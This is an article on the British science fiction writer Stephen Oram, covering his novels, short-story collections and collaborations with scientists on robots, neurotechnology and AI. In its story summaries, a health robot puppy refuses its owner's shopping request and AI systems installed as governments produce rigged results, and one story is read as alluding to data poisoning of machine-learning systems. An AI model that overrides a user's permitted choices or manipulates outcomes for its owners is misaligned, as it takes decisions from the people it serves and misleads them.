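# Stephen Oram: near-future science fiction writer and collaborator with scientists

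## From programming and the civil service to fiction: the early novels and Virtual Futures

Stephen Oram is a British science fiction writer who lives in London. His novels and short stories deal with artificial intelligence, robots, neurotechnology and biotechnology. He also works with researchers in those fields, writing stories about where their results might lead. He was a guest on Robot Talk (2024), a podcast about robotics, and three months later he discussed the ethics of emerging technology in *Applied Science Fiction w/ Stephen Oram* (2024), an episode of the FUTURES Podcast.

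Near-future science fiction takes place a few years or decades ahead, in a society the reader still recognises. Oram said in Boots Shoes and Fashion's *Author Interview* in 2026 that he prefers it because readers can fill in much of the world for themselves, which leaves more room for the characters. Flash fiction, or microfiction, means very short stories, which can often be read aloud in five to ten minutes. Applied science fiction is written for a practical purpose, such as informing research, policy or public debate. Foresight is the structured exploration of what could happen, rather than a prediction of what will.

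Oram had several careers before he started writing. He described them in an interview with Justin Richards for BCS, the British professional body for computing, some time after his first story collection came out in 2017. He grew up in Kettering, a small market town where he never felt he fitted in, and became one of the first trainee programmers at GEC, then a large British electronics and engineering company. He had thirteen seconds of processor time a week on the mainframe. He would run a punch card, spend a couple of days working out what had happened, and come back for another brief run. Later he was around Shoreditch in east London when the cluster of technology firms known as "Silicon Roundabout" was just starting to form. He drifted out of IT through a variety of jobs and ended up as a civil servant, "which was not where I was aiming for". He decided to write in the early 2010s and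 was still working in a bureaucracy when Richards interviewed him.

On his website, Oram traces his interest in outsiders and conformity to punk, squatting and time in a religious group he calls a cult. He writes that the squatters and the believers had more in common than one might expect, since both badly wanted not to conform and both had strong moral codes.

The office job influenced him too. He told Richards he was curious whether machine learning might end up redesigning bureaucracies once software starts to make or recommend their decisions, and whether it would carry existing bias into them or help remove it. These questions are more about institutions than machines, and both of his early novels are about institutions that have stopped working for the people inside them.

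### Quantum Confessions and Fluence

*Quantum Confessions* (Oram, 2014) is set in a society split between people who believe in absolute truth and people who don't. Oram told Richards that a propaganda war between the two camps has worn away everybody's belief in anything. Two characters with a shared history end up on opposite sides. Grey, a high performer with attitude, joins an organisation called The Project. Aled, torn between his morals and his desires, receives custody of something called The Proof of Existence. Society is failing around them, and experimenters are looking for a link between quantum physics and a supreme being.

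The book's central device comes from quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in a combination of several possible states until a measurement yields one definite result. Some interpretations of the theory give the observer a special role in that step. Oram extends the idea to the whole of history. In the novel, an ultimate observer defines the chain of realities that actually exist, and whoever can tap into that observer can rewrite the past. No such mechanism exists in physics, but the device makes the political quarrel literal, because a fact about the past holds only for as long as the observer keeps it. When Richards remarked that the plot sounded like current events in America, Oram agreed that the book, by then four or five years old, was becoming "more and more pertinent".

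The second novel, *Fluence* (Oram, 2015), is closer to the subjects that later brought him into laboratories. It is set in a London without politicians, where corporations run the country. In outline, people build up an influence rating through what they do on social media. Once a year, on Pay Day, algorithms use the ratings to place everyone in a colour-coded stratum, which determines which jobs they can get, where they can live and who their friends are. Someone who falls to a lower stratum can therefore lose all three at once, and presumably starts the next year with worse housing and friends who are less able to help.

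The story takes place in the last week before Pay Day, when people on the feed are frantically trying to raise their ratings. Amber, who is young, ambitious and rising, cheats to improve hers. Martin is burnt out after years of struggle and barely holds on to what he has. Their cases show that the rating is a poor measure because it rewards skill at raising it, which may have nothing to do with whether someone would do a job well or deserves a flat. The people above the strata and those who have opted out are not part of the contest, but both groups have their own schemes.

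It is less clear who allocates the strata. In the publisher's current description, algorithms do it, but in an earlier version, which Barber reprinted with a review in November 2015, "the controlling corporations" do. Both can be true if the corporations own the algorithms, as they presumably do in a country they run. The difference would still matter a good deal to Martin, because he could at least try to argue with a company.

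Pete Barber's review for the blog Books and Pals is more critical than the praise on the publisher's page. He gave *Fluence* four stars and enjoyed its "wild imaginings" and colour-coding. His main complaint was that the central theme is unclear, with some scenes so directionless that he could not see how they advanced the story. He also pointed out that a layered society controlled by a few conglomerates is a fairly common theme in dystopian fiction. *Fluence* did, however, come out more than a year before *Nosedive*, the October 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people's social ratings decide what housing they can get.

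Oram has more or less conceded the point about crowding, though without mentioning Barber. He told Richards that while writing novels he kept having ideas about different technologies and wanted to push them all into the books, but "realised that was a bad idea". He needed another outlet for the ideas he left out.

### Virtual Futures and the turn to short fiction

Virtual Futures is a London-based organisation that runs public events on technology. Wallace (2018), in *Near Future Fictions Salon*, traces it to a series of conferences in the mid-1990s whose organisers wanted a new discipline to confront the technologisation of culture. By the time Oram came across it, it was a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose. Its director, Luke Robert Mason, was hosting regular "salons" at which a panel of experts debated before an audience.

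The salon that drew Oram in was about sex robots. According to Virtual Futures' *Fucking Machines* (2015), it took place on 3 November 2015 at Lights of Soho and was prompted by a new campaign against the development of such machines. The campaigners argued that sex robots objectify women and would deepen inequality. Kate Devlin, a computer scientist on the panel, shared some of their concerns but opposed a ban because she thought it would shut down discussion while the technology was still at an early stage. Ian Pearson, a futurologist, forecast that smart machines might demand sex lives of their own within ten years. Dan O'Hara, a lecturer in literature, discussed earlier treatments of the theme, from *Frankenstein* to J. G. Ballard.

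Oram was in the audience. He told Richards that a couple of the questions from the floor caught his imagination, and he wrote a short story based on the evening. He sent it to Virtual Futures and asked them to check the facts. The idea of a writer in residence grew out of that exchange.

By 2 February 2016, Virtual Futures (2016) was billing Oram as its "Near-Future Fiction Author in Residence", at a salon on devices that stimulate the brain with weak electric currents or magnetic fields. Researchers, an artist and a do-it-yourself "brain-hacker" debated whether such devices work, whether they are safe and how far to regulate them. Virtual Futures' *Engineering Life* (2016), on 25 April, covered synthetic biology and artists who use living tissue as a material. Virtual Futures' *Prosthetic Envy* (2016), on 31 May, discussed why anybody might want to swap a healthy limb for a bionic one, with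 two users of bionic hands on the panel. Furtherfield's *Join the Future Machine Procession in Finsbury Park* mentions the same subjects, and its biography of Oram calls him Virtual Futures' 2016 author in residence.

Oram wrote a story on the theme of each evening and read it before the audience questioned the experts. After a discussion of, say, the regulation of brain stimulators, the story gave people a particular situation to think about when their turn came to speak. In *Virtual Futures*, an announcement that gives the organisation's side of the history, Oram (2018) describes the residency as a creative counterbalance to theoretical and technical talk and calls it a success. The evidence given is the audience's applause, so this is best read as the organisers' opinion of their own programme.

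The residency changed what Oram wrote and whom he knew. A slot of five or ten minutes allows far less world-building than a novel, and he found he liked the compression and hearing reactions directly. The speakers were also a better source of research than the articles and YouTube videos he had relied on before. Christine Aicardi, a panellist at the brain-stimulation salon, was from the Human Brain Project Foresight Lab, the team at King's College London that studied the social and ethical consequences of a large EU neuroscience project. Oram was soon working with scientists at King's.

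Events devoted to the stories began in 2017. The Kurzweil Library's *Near-Future Fictions Vol. 01* (2017) announced the first, on 27 February, as the start of a "brand-new events series". The theme was "Interrogating the Future", and the organisers wanted an alternative to the way the technology elite evangelises for its products. Virtual Futures' *Interrogating the Future* lists a mix of authors. Oram read "Pumped Up Presidents", and Aicardi and Nicola Fawcett, a clinical research fellow at Oxford, also read stories they had written. Some of the scientists were now writing fiction themselves, whereas at the salons Oram had supplied the fiction and the experts had done the explaining.

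Virtual Futures' *Near-Future Fictions* dates the series from 2017 to 2019 and describes eleven themes, including automation, infection, war, reproduction and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Special events included a New York edition, Virtual Futures' *Techno-Prophecies* (2018), at The New School. The organisers made the case for fiction as a way of thinking about technology and also hoped to find new writers, especially ones atypical of the science fiction scene.

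Virtual Futures calls Oram the lead curator of the series. He described himself to Richards as "one of the lead curators", which fits the programmes better. He curated the "Virtual Persons" evening in March 2018 with Britta Schulte, a doctoral student who also wrote science fiction. For a later evening on the future of work, Virtual Futures' *Lasting Labours*, he worked with Allen Ashley, who ran the Clockhouse London Writers, a group Oram belonged to.

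The readings led to two anthologies, both edited by Oram with Tom Ward and O'Hara, the literature lecturer from the sex-robots panel. Virtual Futures published the first, *Near-Future Fictions Vol. 1*, in 2019 as a slim paperback of eighteen stories. NewCon Press, a science fiction publisher, published the second, *Vital Signals*. O'Hara's *New Virtual Futures Book* gives its publication date as 15 February 2022. It has about thirty stories in four parts, which SFcrowsnest's review of *Vital Signals* lists as "Virtual Persons", "Post-Brain", "Disease" and "Conflict". These roughly match the themes of the four spring 2018 evenings, and several of the stories were on the programme for "Virtual Persons".

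Stories that work when read to an audience do not always work in print. Duncan Lawie, reviewing *Vital Signals* for the British Science Fiction Association, found "more misses than hits" and thought most of the stories were not memorable. His clear favourite was the longest, Tim Maughan's "Safe From Harm", because it had room for rounded characters and a situation with some depth. Oram himself had noticed this limitation of the short form. Lawie was also frustrated at first by three consecutive stories about gaming one's social media presence. On a second look, he thought this might be the editors' purest success, since close variations on one idea show how strong a hold it has on people. Oram had based *Fluence* on the same idea seven years earlier.

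### Books

Oram's first four books came out with SilverWood Books, a company that offers its services to authors who are thinking of self-publishing, and all four are on SilverWood Books' *Stephen Oram Author Page*. Oram (2025), in *We Are Not Anonymous*, used the imprint Nudge the Future Fiction, which shares its name with his online newsletter. According to SFcrowsnest's *Brain Fruit by Stephen Oram (book review)*, the Swedish press L'il Factory limited his novella to 500 hardback copies. He has also co-edited four anthologies, including the two from Virtual Futures and *All Tomorrow's Futures* (2024), which Greenbelt's *Stephen Oram* classes as applied science fiction. Author Wars' *Stephen Oram*, an online bibliography, supplies the date of the third story collection, and NewCon Press' *Stephen Oram* that of the second. In 2026 he was finishing another novella. The books he has written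 himself are:

- 2014: *Quantum Confessions*, SilverWood Books
- 2015: *Fluence*, SilverWood Books
- 2017: *Eating Robots and Other Stories*, SilverWood Books
- 2019: *Biohacked & Begging*, SilverWood Books
- 2023: *Extracting Humanity and Other Stories*
- 2025: *We Are Not Anonymous*, Nudge the Future Fiction
- 2025: *Brain Fruit*, L'il Factory

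## How his stories treat AI, robots and altered minds

Oram usually starts a story with a piece of technology. He told Richards that people tend to discuss new technology as if it were "removed from the messiness of everyday life", so he asks what it would look like on an ordinary day, then how messy that might get and how it might get twisted. The answers give him a situation, and the story then "pretty much takes over", sometimes surprising him.

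"The Thrown-Away Things", in his first collection, *Eating Robots and Other Stories* (2017), shows the procedure. Its technology is the internet of things, everyday objects with small computers that exchange data over a network. The everyday mess is that people keep upgrading and discard things faster and faster. The twist is that the discarded objects, none of them dangerous alone, operate together in a way their programmers didn't expect and take revenge on their uncaring owners.

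Devices that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. As a made-up example, suppose a smart lock is programmed to stay shut whenever another device reports a threat, and a smoke alarm is programmed to report smoke as a threat. Each rule is sensible, and each maker can test its own product thoroughly. But if the two are connected, the lock will trap people inside a burning house. A home with twenty connected devices has 190 possible pairs, so probably nobody has tested them all.

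Oram calls this "revenge", which suggests that the objects resent their treatment, but he also told Richards that they do the damage with the algorithms and criteria people gave them. On that explanation, the harm can happen without anyone wanting it. It is also hard to say who is responsible, because each maker sold a safe product and the owners only threw things away.

*Eating Robots* has thirty stories in 107 pages. Richards mentions an over-engineered car, a health-enhancing mirror and a shortage of antibiotics, and the publisher's summary describes bailiffs who repossess limbs. The book ends with academics' replies to questions in some of the stories, which Conyngham (*Eating Robots*, 2017) found an "interesting if unexpected counterpoint". *Biohacked & Begging* (2019) has twenty-five stories and *Extracting Humanity* (2023) has twenty. A few problems recur in all three books.

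### Prejudice and prediction

In "Poisoning Prejudice", the opening story of *Extracting Humanity*, the narrator blames powerful people for the death of her family and uses algorithms to take a slow revenge on them. Runalong the Shelves' *Extracting Humanity and Other Stories by Stephen Oram* (2023) lists crime, morality scores and the manipulation of data among its themes. The story's title presumably alludes to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a machine-learning system depends on so that it reaches the wrong conclusions. Allen Ashley, in a review in Vector's *Applied Science Fiction*, an online selection from the British Science Fiction Association's journal, reads the story as showing how an individual can fight back against harmful algorithms. Her revenge is awkward as well as satisfying, because somebody with worse motives could do the same thing.

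Two other stories in the book concern children too young to object to how they are judged. In "A Mother's Nightmare", a mother worries about her toddler's behaviour in a society that forecasts everybody's worth and future contribution. In "Keeping Family", the forecast comes at birth. Forecasts give whoever allocates care or schooling an easy way to decide where to spend, but the child suffers for being judged on things it hasn't done. They can also be self-fulfilling. If a low score leads to worse care and the child struggles as an adult, the score will seem to have been right. "Standard Deviations", which came out of Oram's work with researchers, applies the same worry to mental health.

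### Shared thoughts and memories

The last story in *Eating Robots*, "Us", is Oram's favourite. The title is short for "unified sentience". The story came from the idea of a hive mind and a friend's question about what it would be like to see a physical manifestation of somebody's mental state. Oram pointed out to Richards that conversation involves two translations, from thought into speech and from speech back into thought, and that things get confused on the way. People who shared thoughts directly would avoid that confusion, but they would also lose the chance to choose what to say, which most people rely on for privacy and much of their tact. Oram loves the story for its mixture of sadness and happiness, and an actor who read it at the book's launch cried.

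"I Want to Be Pure", from the same collection, is about sharing memories. This raises a further problem of consent, since memories usually include other people, who may not want them shared.

Unified Sentience returns in the title story of *Biohacked & Begging*, where the technology has made society more empathetic. A reader on NetGalley describes the empathy as forced. The central character is a beggar who longs for physical connection while everybody else is absorbed in the technological kind. Feeling someone's distress evidently doesn't always lead to helping them, since a passer-by who can't shut the feeling out might give money or might just want the beggar moved on.

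Critics disagree about this story. In his *Starburst* review, *Biohacked & Begging*, McNamara calls it "gorgeously empathetic" and thinks it shows the collection at its best. Speculiction's *Review of Biohacked & Begging by Stephen Oram* (2019) uses it as the main example of what is wrong with the book. The reviewer likes the idea but objects that Oram introduces it within a page, alongside other society-changing inventions. Readers need to know how the technology works and what else depends on it before they can suggest improvements, such as adjusting or abolishing it.

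The objection has some force because Christine Aicardi's foreword presents the stories as starting points for conversation. The objection probably matters more for some conversations than others. People can discuss whether anyone should have to feel a stranger's pain without knowing how the device works, but they need to know that to make much progress on how to regulate it.

### What counts as a person

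"Chimy and Chris" first drew notice outside Oram's own books when NewCon Press included it in *Best of British Science Fiction 2020*. Ashley singles it out for the questions it raises about what it means to be "human / alive / real". These are three different qualities, since a robot is real but not alive, and a plant is alive but not human. A convincing copy of a dead relative might seem human to the family without being alive, and they could disagree about whether it was real.

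"Haptic Father" brings that sort of argument into a home. Teenage Tommy has to use the name Father for a haptic suit, which reproduces the sense of touch. The household worships the suit, and he doesn't understand why. According to Runalong the Shelves, the reader too learns the family secret only when it is far too late. Ashley calls the result "a compelling Oedipal tragedy". The suit may comfort the rest of the family, but Tommy suffers for a pretence he didn't choose.

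Two stories in *Biohacked & Begging* are about human bodies. The busker in "Mr Enhancement" takes his mostly artificial body apart, piece by piece, in front of an audience. In "Modified Manhood", the law treats people as adults only if they are fertile. Oram also likes to put intelligence in unexpected places, such as the artificially intelligent moss in "The Mythical Moss", from *Eating Robots*. He told Richards that this biological side interests him in some ways even more than AI does.

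In "The Envoy of the Ultimate Observer", an alien spends a year on Earth and reports on whether humanity deserves to survive. The title recalls the ultimate observer of *Quantum Confessions*. At thirty pages, the story is one of the few with room to develop, but McNamara found it listless and smug, while the NetGalley reader gave it five stars.

### Bodily data and precarious work

"Bits 'N' Bacon" started as a piece for Cybersalon, a London group that discusses digital technology. *Episode #1 Health* (Oram, 2021) opens with Andy, a widower who wants some bacon. Yoshi, his plastic puppy, has analysed his health conditions and won't put bacon on the shopping list. It also keeps showing videos of his dead wife across its forehead. Andy hasn't looked a doctor in the eye for years and gets visits from a nurse whose name he can't quite remember.

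Besides the puppy, the health company relies on nanobots in pre-packaged food. These microscopic machines register their passage through the body, so the company can be certain who ate what. If Andy eats bacon, his biodata loses its value, a risk separate from any harm to his heart. The company gains reliable data and Andy gets some protection from himself, but he no longer decides what to have for breakfast. People who want to decide for themselves can turn to a black market. The story is comic, but the puppy may well be right about the bacon, and Oram makes it hard to judge how much that should count.

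In "ReConned", from *Biohacked & Begging*, a father buys a health drone to monitor and protect his children, with disastrous results. Like Andy's puppy, the drone is meant to look after people, so it is hard to object to until something goes wrong.

"Adtatter Love" is Ashley's favourite story in *Extracting Humanity*. In it, people earn money by riding the London Underground all day with an electronic advertisement embedded in their foreheads, where other passengers can't easily avoid seeing it. The work needs no skill, and all they sell is their time and a space on their bodies. In "William Dreams", a man works in his sleep, keeping the world going for an employer that pays badly. In "In Trust We Trust", many small currencies exist side by side, but the main character is still refused credit. Technology makes new kinds of work possible in these stories, but workers have about as little bargaining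 power as before. Ashley notes how often Oram's characters begin a story needing to earn the day's wage and a meal.

### We Are Not Anonymous

Oram's third novel, *We Are Not Anonymous* (2025), spans two decades in an England flooded by climate change and divided by politics into three countries. Landowners can take away people's universal basic income, a regular payment meant for everybody, for the slightest reason. Kai leads the Narcissists, a technological elite, and directs the company OmegaSimera. Naomi helps lead Resist and Regain, the movement against him. Beth is an ambitious "caster", a kind of independent reporter.

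Rosie Oliver's SFcrowsnest review, *We Are Not Anonymous by Stephen Oram (book review)*, gives the fullest account of the plot. The story begins with a protest outside OmegaSimera's headquarters over the exploitation of children. When the company's robot police send in swarms of drones, the demonstrators hold up their globules, devices that have replaced smartphones, and chant the words of the title. Unlike protesters who hide their identities, they insist on theirs because they refuse to let the company blend their data into an average. This is brave, since it presumably makes them easier to punish later.

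Naomi sends Beth to Selby in Yorkshire, where workers are building a seawall out of obsolete objects. Children crawl through the gaps to scavenge valuable materials before the workers pour in the binding agent. Beth helps a man called Tam rescue a child lost inside, just before the wall sets. She later marries Tam, and their own child, Alex, gets caught up in the exploitation of children. Beth and Naomi set out to rescue Alex from Freeship One, a vast ship on which Kai takes new technology from port to port. Some of it comes from experiments on children, which Kai also hopes will speed up human evolution.

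AI gives Kai a way into government. Runalong the Shelves' *We Are Not Anonymous by Stephen Oram* describes how the tech leaders offer countries AI as a replacement for their rulers. Populations can choose between political systems, including communal government and one based on the Levellers, the English radicals of the 1640s who wanted a much wider vote. The programs then produce suspiciously similar results. Somebody with an agenda wrote the code, not the people who chose between the systems, although the similarity alone doesn't prove fraud, since two honest governments might respond to the same flood in the same way. People who don't conform are "zeroed" and have to scrape a living at the edges of society.

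Resist and Regain fights this with open protest and quieter work to undermine Kai's AIs. In one line, the resistance calls "unfettered belief" in the flawlessness of AI "species suicide". This criticises faith in the machines more than the machines themselves, and the movement does not oppose technology as such. Oram told Boots Shoes and Fashion that he had already written short stories about activists who redirect a technology towards the common good and wanted to explore the idea further. While writing the novel, he came across the term "thrutopian", for stories about the route to a better future, and thought it fitted.

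Oram found Kai the hardest character to write because real "tech-bros" kept catching up with his extremes. He drew on Douglas Rushkoff's book *Survival of the Richest*, and said that ideologies "at the intersection of longtermism and effective altruism" shocked him more than any technology he came across. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Neither recommends experiments on children, so Kai is better read as Oram's idea of where a powerful man might take such reasoning than as a portrait of people who hold these views.

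The short stories usually show power from the viewpoint of people subject to it. Andy deals with a puppy and a nurse, and the owners of the health company do not appear. The novel is long enough to show how an owner goes from selling devices to running governments, and how long it takes to organise against him. Only the last story in *Extracting Humanity* comes close to this. Its protesters, Madeleine and Sara, face an extreme punishment for rebelling, and Ashley compares them to the women who camped at Greenham Common in the 1980s to protest against nuclear missiles.

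Representing power through a character has a drawback, though. Oliver thinks a main message of the novel is that objects are good or bad depending on how people use them. That fits a book with Kai in it, but not the earlier story "The Thrown-Away Things", where harm happens although nobody misuses anything. If harm can happen that way, removing Kai would solve only part of the problem.

Oliver recommends the novel but often lost track of time between scenes and used Alex's age as a guide. She found the rapid changes near the end bewildering and somewhat unbelievable. The reviewer at Runalong the Shelves wanted to know more about Beth and Naomi as people, and sometimes felt that they were there to make the book's arguments, which slowed the pace. Oram, however, regards Beth as complex and flawed. The cover praise is warmer, though publishers choose such quotations to sell books. The BSFA reproduces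 a line from the novelist Ken MacLeod, who says the book "imagines and encourages" a fight out of the future that cyberpunk projected.

### Critical response

Ashley makes the largest claim for the short fiction, writing in Vector's *Retaining Humanity* (2023) of an "Oramverse", a recognisable style and set of concerns that Oram has developed over three collections. Ashley founded Oram's writers' group and calls Oram "a great friend", so his praise needs more discounting than his criticisms. He thinks a couple of pieces in *Extracting Humanity* are weaker than the rest, perhaps because four of the stories came from collaborations with scientists that imposed short deadlines or tight guidelines. He also dislikes the opening line of "John Doyle Remains", which is about a girlfriend who eats scabs.

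Other reviewers confirm the consistency but don't always enjoy it. Runalong the Shelves liked *Extracting Humanity* but thought some themes were repeated too much. Morality scores appear in several of the stories, and colours that show a person's value appear in "Connections Count", four years after *Fluence*.

The most common complaint is that the pieces are too short. The Irresponsible Reader's *Eating Robots by Stephen Oram* says that Oram can write but that most of the pieces are scenes more than stories. The reviewer respected them but didn't like any of them, and gave the book three stars. McNamara thought *Biohacked & Begging* often felt "half-finished", although some of its stories held a novel's worth of ideas. Gamified UK's *Eating Robots by Stephen Oram*, by contrast, recommends the short pieces to busy people. Several of these reviewers had free copies, often through publicity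 tours, which tend to attract people who already like this kind of fiction. The Irresponsible Reader also had a free copy and was still critical.

Reviewers also differ on whether Oram leaves readers free to make up their own minds. Linda's Book Bag's *Extracting Humanity by Stephen Oram* (2024) praises him for keeping his own voice out of the way. Speculiction argues that the gloom in *Biohacked & Begging* biases the discussion. In "Pumped-Up Presidents", for instance, descendants of Trump and Putin fight over resources on a live stream, which is hard to defend. The reviews are of different books, but both could be right about either, because an author can refrain from comment and still choose a situation in which only one answer is plausible.

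Oram has long known that people find his stories bleak, which surprises him because he considers himself an optimist. He told Richards that dystopia is easier to write about because a very short story needs tension, and he was toying with writing a "flip side" to each story in *Eating Robots*, more hopeful or more pessimistic than the original. In *Roundup time!*, a 2026 post in his newsletter, he says he has been deliberately writing stories that are "more hopeful not tech-utopian". One story listed there, "Let Them Be", is about the choice between machines people can trust to get on with things and machines they feel they have to watch.

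## How he writes stories with scientists, and what the projects achieved

Christine Aicardi heard Oram read at the brain-stimulation salon in 2016. In *Imagining Tomorrow's Fitzrovia*, Oram recalls that they got talking at the bar afterwards and she asked whether he would like to try out specially written fiction in her work at the Human Brain Project Foresight Lab. He was "immediately hooked" because he would get to meet scientists and see behind the headlines. They have worked together on many projects since.

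One of the lab's main aims was to get the Human Brain Project's own scientists and managers to reflect on where their research might lead. The team had already tried fiction on a small scale. *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, by Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues, describes the short fictional scenes the team wrote to start discussion at a seminar on future medicine in October 2014. With Oram, they could find out what happened when experienced authors wrote the fiction and the public attended.

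### The Bristol robot stories

Aicardi and Oram organised their first project in 2016 with Michael Reinsborough, another Foresight Lab researcher. They chose robotics partly because so much public discussion of robots draws on fiction. Roboticists draw on it too, and often bring up Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics when they debate ethics.

Oram, Jule Owen and Allen Ashley toured the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with Alan Winfield, a roboticist there, and talked to several of his colleagues about their work (Winfield, 2017, *Three stories about Robot Stories*). Each writer had a month to write a short story. An audience at the Bristol Literature Festival then heard the stories on stage, and Winfield, Antonia Tzemanaki and Marta Palau Franco replied for the laboratory. The audience could then comment and ask questions, with the writer Sarah LeFanu moderating. SilverWood Books published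 the stories in 2017 as *Versions of the Future*.

The scientists in Bristol had to respond directly to the stories, unlike the experts at the Virtual Futures salons. A roboticist replying to a story has to address the consequences the writer chose, rather than only those they would choose to mention when explaining a project.

Oram's story "Eating Robots" came from research he learned about on the tour. Researchers at the laboratory were investigating how small robots could get power by digesting organic matter, such as a fly. A robot that finds its own food doesn't have to return to a charger, and this independence can make it seem more alive. In the story, an elderly woman's personal robot goes out on its own and eats her neighbour's robot. A local police officer investigates, and it looks as if the authorities may deactivate and reprogram her robot. The woman has become very attached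 to it and, when forced to choose between it and the officer, she tells it to eat the officer, which it does.

Reinsborough has pointed out that the robot doesn't decide to kill anybody. The crime is the woman's. The robotic devices she depends on for support have also given her power over a police officer, which she presumably wouldn't have had otherwise. On this reading, the story is about how machines change what people can do to each other.

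Engineers should work on a robot's motives if the danger is that it will turn against people. They also need to decide which orders it should refuse if the danger is an owner with a grievance, because a perfectly obedient robot would then be the worst kind to have. But Reinsborough's reading fits the officer's death better than the earlier incident, in which nobody seems to have told the robot to eat the neighbour's robot. The story therefore also has some of the unplanned harm of "The Thrown-Away Things".

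The organisers treated the event as an experiment in public engagement. They interviewed all the participants and collected anonymous feedback from the audience. They also wanted to know what each party gained, since artists often benefit less than scientists from such collaborations. The writers were enthusiastic about presenting their work and meeting scientists, and liked the idea of prompting public debate. The scientists, who make robots, worried at first that the stories would portray robots in a dystopian way.

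The most interesting finding was that the project got roboticists thinking about the role of fiction in their own work. One said they hadn't realised how much their laboratory modelled its research on science fiction. Science fiction had influenced the laboratory before the writers arrived, so this isn't evidence that the three stories changed anything. But a researcher who knows that an idea came from a novel can better judge whether anyone in the real world needs it.

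The evaluation can't show much more than that. The organisers assessed their own event and reported no audience figures alongside these findings. The roboticists had agreed to share a stage with science fiction writers, so they were probably more open to working with them than most of their profession. Winfield had already supplied the idea for Lucy Caldwell's story "The Familiar". Nobody measured whether research at the laboratory changed afterwards, or compared the event with, say, an ordinary public lecture followed by questions.

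The Foresight Lab had the same difficulty with its work as a whole. In 2023, Aicardi and colleagues wrote that they had raised awareness of ethical issues among some Human Brain Project researchers, but that foresight needs mechanisms to influence the priorities and direction of research. They thought foresight researchers should be involved early and have accepted roles with a project's governing bodies. This is hard to arrange in a consortium of more than 500 scientists and engineers, many of whom do basic research that seems far from any application.

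Their clearest lasting result came from workshops the lab held with scientists and engineers whose research might have worrying political, security, intelligence or military uses. Together they developed scenarios resembling science fiction. One concern was the security of open-access supercomputing platforms. The workshops helped to bring about a project-wide working group on such uses. The scientists were imagining misuses of their own work and, unlike the festival audience in Bristol, belonged to an organisation that could set up a group to deal with them.

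### Twins, parents and young people

After Bristol, Aicardi and Oram planned further projects with laboratories at King's College London. Aicardi wanted social scientists and people from the arts and humanities on the panels as well. Public events with scientists alone tend to turn into experts explaining things to everybody else, and she hoped a wider panel would bring out the social side of the stories.

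Oram met Claire Steves, now Professor of Ageing and Health at King's, through Strange Brains, Alien Minds, one of Aicardi's projects there. Steves works at TwinsUK, a department that studies health and ageing in twins. According to TwinsUK's *In conversation with Stephen Oram*, he visited the department, spoke to researchers and spent time with a pair of twins who were entering the study. Unlike in Bristol, he met research subjects as well as researchers.

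The visit led to "Zygosity Saves the Day", which he published in *Biohacked & Begging*. Zygosity is whether twins developed from one fertilised egg, making them identical, or from two, making them non-identical. Garcia writes in *TwinsUK Researcher featured in Science Fiction Book* that the story is about how a healthcare system based on personalised medicine could affect different people. Twins are a good test of such a system. If it tailored treatment only to genes, for example, identical twins would get the same care even if one had spent thirty years in a damp flat and the other hadn't.

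A later King's project brought fiction into the research itself. The researchers were developing an AI tool to measure "expressed emotion", roughly how warmly or critically a parent talks about a child. Expressed emotion helps to predict the child's later mental health, so clinicians could use it to decide which families to help early. But people have to score recordings of the parents, which takes too long for routine use. NCB's *A.I. analysis of 'expressed emotion'* describes how the team automated the transcription and tried producing a score from different combinations of what parents said and how they said it.

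The team wanted to know what young people and parents thought of this, but it is hard to have a view on a tool that no clinic uses yet. So after the team had consulted clinicians, young people, parents and its own researchers, Oram wrote two stories about what might happen if the tool became part of children's mental health assessments. The team read the stories in workshops with young people and parents. *Technology matters*, a peer-reviewed paper, is based on those discussions.

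In his guest editorial for Vector, Oram lists the issues he wanted to raise, including whether it is sensible to predict problems that a young person may never have, whether saving money and helping clinicians justifies automation, and whether the benefits are worth the loss of privacy. Awkwardly, the tool also bases its prediction about the child on a recording of the parent talking. A father who had slept badly before the recording might sound more critical than usual, which could raise his daughter's risk score.

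This is probably the best use of Oram's method as research, because the participants were the kind of people the tool would affect and the researchers could still change it. One weakness is that people were reacting to only two futures, and different stories might have brought out different worries. A story about a child the tool missed, for instance, might make privacy seem less important. Consulting widely beforehand should have reduced this problem, but two stories can't cover everything that might go right or wrong.

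Oram later presented the stories at nine more events, including literature festivals and seminars. They were probably also the stories read at a free public event in Conway Hall, London, which King's College London's *AI predicting mental health possible futures* lists as part of a mental health festival in June. The stories read at Conway Hall were about how AI might predict children's risk of mental health problems in the next ten to twenty years, and a panel of experts discussed them afterwards.

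"Standard Deviations", in *Extracting Humanity*, is very likely one of the two. Ashley describes it in Vector as a story about an AI that predicts somebody's "unknown risk of future mental health issues" and so restricts their choices and liberty. That is almost exactly the project's subject. According to the FUTURES Podcast biography of Oram, the collection also includes stories from his work with scientists.

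### The Cybersalon anthologies

Cybersalon's two anthologies use the same approach with many writers and a wider range of subjects. *22 Ideas About the Future* (2022) has stories alongside contributions from experts, and includes four stories that Oram later collected in *Extracting Humanity*. In *Vector*, Oram quotes one of the experts, the digital identity and digital money specialist David Birch, as saying that the stories about money were less about how it would work than "what it would do to us and our relationships". Birch liked having to think about this because people tend to overestimate a new technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term.

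*All Tomorrow's Futures* (2024), which Oram edited with Benjamin Greenaway, collects stories set in the 2050s about justice, energy, money, health and education. The experts took part from the start. King's College London's *King's academics look into crystal ball in new future gazing sci-fi anthology* (2024) describes how Elizabeth Black, an AI researcher, held workshops with five writers to help them develop their stories about education, then wrote a response to the finished stories. An expert who comes in early can stop a writer from building a plot on a mistake. But she then comments on stories she helped to shape, so her response is less independent than the replies on stage in Bristol.

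Gabrielle Samuel, who researches environmental justice and health, commented on the energy stories. In one, an AI governs an unequal London that is short of electricity and food, and the authorities criminalise some food production and consumption that damages the environment. In another, some very rich people turn their cruise liner into a tax haven where climate laws don't apply. The second story involves almost no new technology, because ships can already leave a country's waters.

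The experts seem to have got different things out of the book. Samuel said the stories brought to life issues she deals with every day, so for her they were mainly a way of reaching other people. Black said they had shown her new perspectives on the consequences of AI, so at least one expert said she had learned something. Steves found working with the writers "nerve wracking, but fun". These comments come from their own university's announcement of the book, which was unlikely to include criticism.

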